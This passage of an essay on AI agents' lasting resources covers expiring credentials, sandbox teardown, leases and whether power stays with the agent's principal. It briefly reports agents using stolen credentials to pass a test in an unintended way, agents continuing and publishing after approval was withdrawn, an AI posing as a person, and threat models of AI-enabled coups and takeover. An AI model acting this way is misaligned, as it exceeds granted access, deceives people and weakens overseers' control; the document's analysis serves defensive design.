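Several critics argue that people produce most of what these personas seem to achieve. 404 Media cites Moltbook as a prime example of how agents are overhyped, because so much of its activity was human. In Tech Policy Press, the philosopher Seth Lazar points out that Truth Terminal never acted entirely on its own. He describes Ayrey as the agent's agent, who consults it and then acts on its behalf.

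None of these cases shows an agent building a large following or fortune and keeping it without a person's help. Truth Terminal accumulated by far the most money and followers, but the critics are right that it did not become rich by itself, because a person chose its posts, created its wallet and sold its coins. The AISI agents invented their identities without being told to, but GitHub closed the accounts before they were worth much.

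The influence is still real when humans are involved, however. Power includes influence over others, and an agent that persuades someone to open a wallet for it can do more than before, even if that person could close it the next day. A persona can also persist without being autonomous. A human operator looked after MJ Rathbun's name, blog and history, and could change the model while leaving them in place.

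The critics mostly doubt that the accounts claiming to be AIs really are, but Lena Brandt was an AI posing as a person, and Demir learned this only because AISI contacted him. A count of accounts that call themselves AI agents would have included many people on Moltbook and missed both accounts that argued with Demir.

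## Designing agents to leave nothing behind

GitHub had to find and suspend the accounts that agents created during the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A developer can instead try to design an agent that leaves little behind. This usually means giving it credentials that expire automatically, setting an end date for the authority its principal delegates, and destroying its computing environment when the task ends.

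### A token that lasts a minute

An ephemeral credential covers one task or a short period, then stops working without anyone revoking it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls the ideal "zero standing privilege", in which an agent never has a stored credential. The agent gets access for a specific task and automatically loses it when the task is complete.

Token exchange is one way to approach this ideal. A program trades one token for another, usually with narrower permissions, by a procedure that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out as an internet standard. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

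1. At 9:00 on Monday, the harness needs a purchase order. It contacts the firm's authorization server, the program that issues tokens, and presents one token identifying the clerk and another identifying the agent.
2. The harness names the system it wants to use and asks for permission to read orders.
3. The server checks the request against the firm's policy. It can refuse, for example if the request names too many systems.
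4. The server returns a new token and its lifetime, which is 60 seconds in the standard's own example.
5. The harness uses the token to fetch the order. At 9:01 the order system stops accepting it.

The clerk's original token may last much longer, and the harness can keep exchanging it for new ones. Revoking the original does not necessarily cancel tokens already issued from it, because the standard leaves this to each implementation. The server may also issue a refresh token if the agent has to work while the clerk is away. Always-on agents often have to do this, so a firm could easily restore the lasting access it wanted to avoid.

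The harness also has to prove its identity to get a token, and using a permanent password would defeat the purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the bootstrap paradox and recommends separating proof of identity from permission to act.

SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, can provide that proof. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how an administrator registers a program by listing properties it must have, such as the user account it runs under. When the harness requests an identity, software on the same machine inspects the running process. If the process matches the registration, the harness receives a signed identity document. *Working with SVIDs*, also from SPIFFE, explains that the harness needs no secret to make the request.

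An agent's identity document lasts one hour by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. SecureW2's *Workload Identity* gives five minutes for the token version and notes that both kinds renew automatically. Because the registration stays in a database, an agent can still have access even a year later unless someone deletes the registration when the firm retires the agent.

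### What a time-bound grant contains

The token from the 9:00 exchange could include these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The clerk | The person for whom the agent acts |
| act | The invoice agent | Who is acting |
| aud | The order system | Where the token works |
| scope | Read orders | What it allows |
| exp | Monday, 9:01 | When it stops working |

Without the "act" field, the agent would be impersonating the clerk, and the order system could not tell them apart.

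*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that describes the AI system and carries a cryptographic link to the person who delegated the authority. A supplier's website could then verify that it was dealing with an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that this person had allowed the action. The credential could also list the agent's limitations. In one of the paper's examples, a medical agent that can read only text logs in with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to assess a patient's video too, and the doctor overlooks the agent's warning that it didn't use all the information.

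Passing authority to a helper makes this harder. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, requires that a helper's permissions never exceed those of whoever delegated them. It recommends a time limit but does not require one. Token exchange can record a chain of delegation in nested "act" fields, but services must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow access. A service following this rule would not refuse the helper just because the firm had stopped the invoice agent that started it.

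*AI Identity* (2026) reports that the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, favours "on-behalf-of" exchanges over impersonation. It also cites a project at the US standards institute NIST that treats the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a barrier to adoption by companies. Two drafts try to fill this gap. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent who is acting for whom, and *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving a chain through several exchanges.

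A grant can also be correct in every field without stating its purpose. A grant to "read orders" could cover this week's reconciliation or a survey of every price the firm pays. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that there is no widely adopted vocabulary for describing the purpose a person approved.

### How many credentials are live at once

When an organisation issues credentials at a steady rate, the average number that work at any moment is

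live credentials = number issued per day × lifetime in days.

Suppose a large firm runs 1,000 agent tasks a day and issues one credential for each:

| Lifetime | Credentials live at once |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.4 |
| 15 minutes | About 10 |
| 1 hour | About 42 |
| 90 days | 90,000, after the first 90 days |
| No expiry | 1,000 more every day, or 365,000 after a year |

If a firm runs 1,000 tasks a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and gives each one a credential that lasts 15 minutes, an average of about 10 credentials are live at any time, because 15 minutes is 1/96 of a day. If the firm ran all the tasks in an eight-hour working day, about 31 credentials would be live during those hours. If it started them all at midnight, 1,000 would be live for the next 15 minutes.

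An intruder who copied every live credential would get far fewer from the firm with 15-minute lifetimes. But the number of credentials doesn't show how much access each one gives. One administrator's token can be more dangerous than ten tokens that each allow access to a single order, and software can do a lot in a few minutes. During the July attack on Hugging Face, an agent used one credential to take full control of two clusters within a second.

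When a credential expires, its *r* in the retention formula falls to zero, but this does not affect whatever the agent obtained while the credential worked.

### Teardown and what to save first

At the start of a task, the harness creates a sandbox from a standard image, a saved copy of the software the agent needs with no data from earlier tasks. It copies in the week's invoices and requests access to the systems involved. As the agent works, files, installed packages and running programs build up in the sandbox. Before destroying it, the harness has to export whatever the firm will need:

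- the matched and disputed invoices;
- a record of the agent's actions, in case somebody has to investigate them;
- unfinished commitments, such as a promise to answer a supplier by Thursday;
- a list of the credentials the agent received and everything it created outside the sandbox.

The harness then blocks new work, revokes the credentials, cancels any outside jobs and deletes the sandbox with its disk. If it deleted the sandbox before exporting the list, it might lose the only record of the accounts it needed to close.

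The export is simplest for the coding agents that Zhu and Cai describe, which return a proposed change for a person to review.

Deleting the sandbox doesn't necessarily stop work the agent has started elsewhere. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, distinguish what common signs of a successful shutdown prove from what could still happen:

| What the firm observes | What it proves | What could still happen |
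|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a cancellation | The service accepted or attempted it | Work already under way finishes |
| The agent's process ends | That process has stopped | Queued messages, scheduled jobs or other credentials take effect |
| The token no longer works | The issuer has revoked that token | A token derived from it still works, or a service completes a request it had already accepted |

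In one example, an agent places a message in a remote queue and makes a reservation. The controller then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the process stop. These steps all succeed, but a remote worker can still read the message and act on the reservation.

Zhu and Wang want every outside service to refuse new actions that depend on the withdrawn authority and to account for those it accepted earlier. If a service can't show that it has done both, their system reports the shutdown as indeterminate, however long the controller waits. In their tests, an action scheduled before the shutdown still went through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone, but was stopped in both runs that withdrew the authority centrally and blocked it at the service. The tests used no real outside providers, so they show that the mechanism can work but not that cloud companies would support it.

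### Short permissions and lasting objects

An agent can use brief access to create things that remain after the access expires. With a token that lasts one minute, the invoice agent could open an account on a supplier's website, schedule a daily check, publish a file or set up a rule that forwards the firm's mail.

Suppose one task in 100 leaves such an object behind. After a year at 1,000 tasks a day, the firm would still have about ten live credentials, but also 3,650 leftover objects. A security team that monitored only credentials would see no change.

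An agent may also act on an approval that is no longer valid. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting the approved script.

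Santos-Grueiro also tested agents that lost their approval while working. Without a notification, agents built on all five models mostly finished their tasks anyway, even when they could have checked whether they still had approval. In programming tasks, agents built on GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models fixed bugs and then released the code. A publishing service that checked only whether the code had changed accepted all 12 releases made after the experimenter had withdrawn approval. A service that checked the approval at release accepted none. In 11 of 12 such cases without a notification, the agents published to a separately authorised test site that their instructions named as a fallback.

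Checking at the last moment prevents an agent from creating something without current approval, but it doesn't close an account that the agent properly opened in May and that nobody needs in July.

### Tags, leases and removal

To deal with leftovers, the firm has to know what they are for. An ownership tag records which task and agent created an object, which person is responsible for it and when it should expire. The harness should write the tag, just as it should write the record of an agent's helpers. The firm can't attach a tag to an account on a supplier's website, but it can keep the same details in its own register.

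A lease removes an object on a fixed date unless a person renews it. If everybody forgets about a leased account, it closes instead of staying open like an ordinary one. Zhu and Wang describe a related method in which credentials lapse if the controller that keeps renewing them disappears.

The calculation for live credentials also shows how well leases work. Suppose agents leave ten objects a day, each with a 30-day lease, and people renew a fraction *q* of leases whenever they come due. The average object lasts 30/(1 − q) days, so the number in existence levels off at

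10 × 30/(1 − q).

With no renewals, this figure is 300. If people renew half the leases, it rises to 600, and if they renew 90 per cent, it reaches 3,000. A manager who always clicks "renew all" removes the limit, and so does a harness that lets agents renew their own leases.

The firm also needs to search regularly for objects that have no current owner. Deleting them immediately could break something still in use. Zhu and Wang give the example of a remote worker that serves two principals. When one withdraws its authority, deleting the worker would interrupt the other's legitimate work, but leaving it unchanged could let it keep using the withdrawn authority. They propose explicitly switching the worker to the remaining authority. If an object's purpose is unclear, the firm could disable it for a month and delete it if nobody complains.

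Such a search would miss anything on somebody else's systems that the harness had not recorded.

### The July 2026 protocol revision

A developer can also remove memory from one layer of a system while keeping it in another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting models to tools, changed in this way in 2026. Previously, a client opened a session with a server and then included the session's identifier in every request. In the new version, each request contains everything the protocol needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the release candidate in May. The final version went live on 28 July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

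The announcement describes the result as "Stateless protocol, stateful applications". In its example, an agent asks a shop's server to create a basket and receives an identifier, basket_id, which it includes when it later adds an item. The protocol keeps nothing between the two requests, but the shop still has the basket. If the invoice agent saved the identifier in its notes, next Monday's run could keep filling the same basket, provided the shop still had the basket and the run had permission to use it.

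The change makes some state easier to control, because the identifier now appears in the model's requests, where the harness can record it. Each long-running job has a similar identifier, which lets a client check, update or cancel the job. However, the revision removed the command for listing jobs, because without sessions the server could not safely limit the list to the right client's jobs. A harness that destroys a sandbox without saving these identifiers may therefore lose the simplest way to stop the jobs.

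### Evidence on adoption and effect

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how many deployed agents use ephemeral credentials. A report summarised by SC Media, on a conference held by the identity software vendor SailPoint, presented temporary access and a human owner for each agent as the next phase of security, which suggests that neither is yet routine. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that many agent frameworks still guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables. Anthropic reports 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, but downloads don't show which version an application uses or what it stores.

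At least one study has measured the effect of limiting permissions task by task. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) used 600 written tasks for a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15. A small language model trained on 500 of the tasks, then predicted the permissions for the other 100. Riskier permissions counted for more in the results.

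Limits based on the agent's department removed 27.9 per cent of the weighted exposure, compared with giving it every permission. Adding limits based on the task raised this to 84.4 per cent. But 21 per cent of tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed, and would fail or need a person's help. The measure counts these mistaken refusals as exposure removed.

Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a necessary permission in only 11 per cent of tasks, but granted more unnecessary ones. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should leave fewer than 10 per cent of tasks without a necessary permission, and that at least 90 per cent of the permissions it granted should be necessary, averaged across types. Neither model met this standard at any setting. The study is by one independent researcher and uses invented tasks. It measures what an agent could misuse during a task, not what would remain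 afterwards.

### What impermanence costs

Relearning the habits of 30 suppliers, at two minutes each, would take the invoice agent an hour a week, which the firm could probably accept. Failing to notice slow changes, such as a supplier raising its prices by 1 per cent every month, would be more serious. The firm's old invoices contain the evidence, but an agent with no memory of earlier weeks has no reason to look for it.

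Short grants also require frequent decisions. Reviewing 1,000 requests a day at 30 seconds each would take a person more than eight hours. That would invite approval fatigue, and Zhu and Cai warn that a prompt may appear only after the important decision has happened. The firm would have to automate routine grants, which brings back the errors that Noyan measured, and save people's attention for unusual ones, such as a new account or a third renewal of the same lease.

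Many customers also want continuity. When OpenAI announced that it would acquire Ona, which provides cloud workspaces, it said the most valuable work of its coding agent Codex took hours or days. It wanted Ona's "secure, persistent environments" so that work could continue after a user closed their laptop. OpenAI profits from longer tasks, but its reasoning is plausible for large projects. OpenAI also said that organisations need control over how agents' credentials are scoped and how their activity is logged. A workspace can be kept for months even if each credential inside it expires within minutes.

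### Keeping memory while limiting authority

The firm could therefore let the invoice agent keep its notes but issue new permissions for each task:

| | Nothing carries over | Notes carry over, authority does not |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the next task | Instructions and new permissions | The same, plus notes |
| Unfinished plan | Lost unless the harness exported it | Resumes if the new permissions allow it |
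| Planted instruction | Disappears unless it is also in the firm's records | Can affect later tasks |
| Theft between tasks | The agent has nothing to steal | The thief gets notes but no working credentials |

For most office work, keeping the notes seems better, because they save the agent from repeating its work and a clerk can correct them. The firm would still avoid the risks of durable permission that Zhu and Cai describe.

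The arrangement works only if the notes contain no passwords, so the credentials have to stay in a vault that the agent can't read. The agent can also still be misled by its own notes. If someone plants a note with instructions to accept a supplier's new bank details without checking, the agent could misuse the permission to edit records that it properly receives on Monday. Making the permission expire sooner wouldn't help, because the agent could misuse it within seconds of receiving it. The firm would need a person or program that doesn't rely on the agent's notes to check such changes.

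Carrying nothing over to the next task makes more sense for an agent that opens suspicious files or takes part in a hacking test. Its notes are more likely to contain something harmful, and the firm or laboratory can export the results for people to read without passing them to the next agent.

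## Whether the power belongs to the agent or to its principal

If the firm lets the invoice agent keep its notes and gives it new permissions every Monday, the agent gets better at its job each month. That improvement could give more power to the agent, the firm that runs it, the clerk who gives it work, or the company that developed its model.

### Four tests

Four questions help to establish whose power a stock is:

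- Who can revoke it?
- Who decides how to use it?
- Who benefits from it?
- Could it be used against the principal?

A delivery driver decides which roads to take in the company's van, but the company can take back the keys and profits from the deliveries. Few people would count the van as part of the driver's own power. They might if the driver used it at weekends to work for a competitor and the company couldn't get it back.

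Here, an agent's "benefit" means that the stock helps the agent towards a goal its principal doesn't share. If the two have the same goals, any gain for one also benefits the other.

In the invoice example, the clerk is the user, the firm deploys the agent and another company developed the model:

| Stock | Who can revoke it | Who decides its use | Who benefits | How it could harm the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
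| Memory | The firm, a clerk who can edit the file, or the developer if it stores the notes | The agent, during each run | The firm, and the clerk, who has less to explain | A planted note sends a payment to a thief |
| Weights | The developer | The developer | The developer and its customers, including the firm's competitors | Competitors' agents use a skill learned from the firm's work |
| Credentials | The firm, the service that issued them, or the clerk for delegated access | The agent, or anyone with a copy | The firm | The agent sends a supplier a false demand |
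| Money | The firm or the card company | The agent, up to its limit | The firm and its sellers | The agent rents a server nobody needs |
| Successor agents | The firm, if it knows about them | The successors, on the invoice agent's instructions | The firm, until the work is done | A forgotten agent keeps emailing suppliers |
| Persona | The firm can close the address, and suppliers can stop trusting it | The agent writes the messages under the firm's rules | The firm | The agent deceives suppliers in the firm's name |

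The agent makes many of the decisions, but it doesn't clearly benefit from any of these stocks. The firm holds most of the power, though the developer controls the weights. The clerk can withdraw delegated access but has little say over anything else.

These criteria give different results for the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents decided how to use the stolen credentials, and they used them to try to pass a test in a way OpenAI had not intended. The result for OpenAI was a security incident. For about two days, this access was the agents' own power by every criterion except revocation, since Hugging Face could still cut it off.

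### Agents as instruments

The table mostly supports the view that agents are instruments, so whatever they accumulate strengthens the people who deploy them. Drexler similarly expected organisations to use bounded AI services to pursue power for themselves.

In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues described an extreme case, the AI-enabled coup, in which a small group or even one person uses AI to take over a country. Ordinary coups need soldiers and officials, who may refuse to take part. A leader with enough capable AI systems loyal to them could do without those people. The leader would gain this power by giving agents lasting access to weapons, communications and government computers.

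One reply is that such a leader would have to trust the AI completely, and few people would be left to keep it in check. A human coup attempt could then become an AI takeover. But a system that seized a country and handed it over as instructed would have shown a good deal of obedience. The two sides disagree about whether it would keep obeying once nobody could force it to.

### Losing control while keeping ownership

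Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without a coup or any AI seeking power. Societies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies, governments and armies have always needed human workers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

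If AI did most of the work, people would lose this leverage along with their wages. A government that depended on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some states that depend on oil. Its security forces would no longer include people who could refuse an order. A company that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind its competitors. Each change would make the others harder to resist, because companies that grew rich from AI could use the money to influence politics and culture.

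Elections and property titles could remain in place through this. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who make the decisions in name but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, write those laws and explain what they mean. In the invoice example, a manager might still sign the payment list every Friday long after losing the ability to tell whether it was right.

Davidson replied in some rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that people would still own the capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AIs do earn wages, competition between easily copied AIs may push wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. Most people could still lose their influence to a small number of others. Davidson doubts that the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would compete so fiercely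 that they all lost control, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Davidson's argument is stronger on ownership than on control. Shareholders can collect dividends for decades without influencing a company, and their right to the money depends on a state that enforces it. Truthful advisers would help only people who wanted to listen. When Davidson tries to make the strongest opposing case, most people in it choose AIs that flatter them and play down the danger. The cautious minority start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

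Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition. People respond to what they expect AI to do, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, so he thinks serious social conflict could begin before very advanced AI arrives. Early conflict would make a smooth, unnoticed decline less likely, but the opposition could still lose. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make protest easier to prevent.

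These are all forecasts about systems far more capable than an invoice agent, and in each of them most people could lose influence. Even in the firm, the agent might leave the owners with more power and the clerk with less.

### What an agent can own

Kulveit and colleagues mention in passing that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves". No agent can currently own itself legally. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that US law doesn't recognise AI systems as legal persons, so they have no rights or duties of their own.

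Lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such bills. Tennessee's is Senate Bill 837, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

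The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personhood. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, says this means they could not be spouses, company officers, property holders, employees or employers, according to WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026). He wants to stop AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions. But Trau's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before its legislature's December deadline.

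As AI Frontiers points out, these laws have little immediate effect because AI systems had no such rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. They also concern legal title, which matters less for power than control does. An agent with the only working copy of a cryptocurrency key decides where the money goes, whoever legally owns that money.

An agent could also get something close to ownership through a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may already permit this. A founder sets up a limited liability company, adopts an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, and then leaves the company. The company then has no human member but can still own property and sign contracts. State laws commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, so the founder would need a way around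 that rule. If a court accepted the arrangement, the software would decide how to use the company's money and no human owner would profit from it, although the state could still dissolve the company.

The state bans don't settle the matter. AI Frontiers notes that they leave open whether agents that are not legal persons can run a corporation, which is itself a legal person.

Argentina has gone furthest towards inviting such companies. In June 2026 President Javier Milei announced a bill for "non-human corporations" run by AI. According to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, the bill is less radical than that name suggests, because an "automated company" would need a human administrator to oversee it and would be liable for any damage its AI caused. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, adds that it would need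 a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Unlimited liability would put a person's own savings at risk, giving that person a strong reason to supervise the software.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting advanced AI systems hold property and make contracts could help the legal system hold them accountable. AI Frontiers develops the argument, noting that if an agent with its own goals harms somebody, it may be hard to prove that any person or company was at fault. A court could fine an agent that had money, or bar it from buying computing power, and the threat might make it behave better even if it felt no fear.

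The same rights would also make it easier for an agent to accumulate wealth at other people's expense, as AI Frontiers acknowledges. A fine works only if the agent has something to lose, so control through fines requires the kind of accumulation that others want to prevent. Fines would also be hard to enforce against an agent that could move its money to a copy before the court acted. Nobody has yet tested whether legal incentives would change an AI system's behaviour.

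### Which part is the agent?

A court that wanted to fine an agent would have to decide what to fine. The philosopher David Chalmers has asked what people are talking to when they talk to a language model, since it might be the model itself, one running copy of it or something that lasts only as long as the conversation. For the invoice agent, the choice changes who has accumulated what:

| What counts as the agent | What it has after a year |
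|---|---|
| One running instance | Whatever the harness has given it this week |
| The model | Nothing from this firm, unless the developer trained on its records |
| The harness, with its memory and credentials | The notes, the mailbox login and about 51 website accounts |
| The persona | The suppliers' trust |

Over six months, the firm could replace the model, then delete the notes, then change the email address. Little of the original agent would be left, but the website accounts would still work.

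A simple experiment by Shkolnikov shows how a system can improve even as the programs controlling it are replaced. In a simulated dish, a tiny program steers a body for a limited time, which lasts longer if the body stays near food. When the time runs out, a slightly altered copy of a surviving program takes over the same body, with its position and speed unchanged. In one version, the share of time spent near food rose from about 3 per cent to between 68 and 86 per cent. No single program produced this increase, and none lasted to the end. Shkolnikov concludes that alignment has to be a property of the whole continuing system, and he wants authority to stay outside the part that adapts. His programs had only 20 adjustable numbers, so the experiment is a useful illustration but poor evidence about language models.

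Counting the model as the agent makes the stock of accounts look much larger. If 10,000 firms ran the same model and each had 51 accounts, its copies would together have access to 510,000 accounts. But each copy could use only its own firm's accounts unless the copies found a way to share them. The developer is better placed to use the accounts together, because it can change the behaviour of every copy with one update.

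The answer may also depend on whether the model regards all its copies as itself, as in the debate over reward-seeking.

To work out who holds the power, it seems best to start with the accumulated resources and ask who or what can use them next. A firm that wants to limit accumulation has to find the accounts that agents have opened, whether or not philosophers agree on which agent opened each one.

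### Assistants that are hard to leave

The company that deploys an always-on assistant often also developed the model. The user is the principal, but the company runs the computer and stores the memory.

The more an assistant accumulates, the more its user loses by leaving. Google, for example, has let people create "Gems", versions of Gemini with their own instructions. According to Shivam, Google will start replacing them in November 2026 with "Skills", reusable instructions that can include documents and images, and expects to move existing Gems across. This is convenient for people who stay, but anyone who switches to OpenAI's dots would have to copy or rebuild their instructions, reconnect their apps and explain their projects again.

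Suppose a user teaches an assistant one item of information a week, 2 per cent of the items it holds go out of date each week, and each item would take ten minutes to teach to a competitor's assistant. After a year the assistant has about 32 useful items, which would take 5.3 hours to replace. If the user values an hour at £20, switching then costs about £106, and this rises over later years towards a limit of about £163. A competitor with an equally good product would have to save the user more than the switching cost, so the provider could charge nearly that much extra in total without losing the customer. If the user could export 80 per cent of the items in a form the competitor accepted, the cost of switching after a year would fall to about £21.

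These figures are invented, and a business with hundreds of workflows would face much higher costs. Still, the example shows how the user and the provider can both gain from the same memory. The user saves time every week and the provider gains a customer who is reluctant to leave, while the assistant itself may gain nothing.

A provider could also use what the assistant knows to influence the user. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz raised the worry that a more powerful party could use personalised AI advisers to manipulate the people they advise. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that his proposed design should rule out interference by third parties if developers honour it. The user still has to rely on the provider to behave well, and what the user would lose by leaving makes it harder to punish bad behaviour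 by switching providers.

### When revoking costs too much

The user of such an assistant can cancel it at any time, just as the firm can close the invoice agent's mailbox account in a minute. But either may decide that it would lose too much by doing so. Once revocation would be that harmful, power has begun to move away from the principal, even though the principal can still formally revoke the agent's access.

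In the agent's first month, the firm could have returned the work to the clerk at a cost of perhaps £500. Two years later, the clerk has left, nobody else knows the suppliers' habits, and replacing the agent would cost £20,000. Suppose the agent then starts accepting overcharges that a replacement would refuse, at a cost to the firm of £6,000 a year. If the firm looks three years ahead, it expects to lose £18,000 by keeping the agent and £20,000 by replacing it, so it keeps the agent. In the first month, it would have given the work back to the clerk over a much smaller loss.

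The harder it is for a principal to revoke an agent's power, the worse the agent, or the company behind it, can generally serve the principal before the principal acts. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pressure across a whole society, where people who avoid AI find it increasingly hard to take part in cultural life. They compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

The firm has lost power to the agent only if doing without the agent would be very expensive and the agent also decides how to use what it has, in ways the firm would stop if it could afford to. The expense alone is not enough, because the firm would also find it very expensive to do without electricity, which doesn't decide which invoices to pay. The benefit may also go to somebody else. In the example, the suppliers receive the overcharges, so the firm has lost some control of its money without the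 agent gaining anything.

The firm can measure how hard it would be to do without the agent before it has to. Once a year it could stop the agent for a week, have people do the work, and record how long they took and what went wrong. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make and the amount they spend without supervision. If the test week went worse every year and the agent's share of decisions kept rising, the firm could still train another clerk or copy the suppliers' details into its own records while that was cheap.
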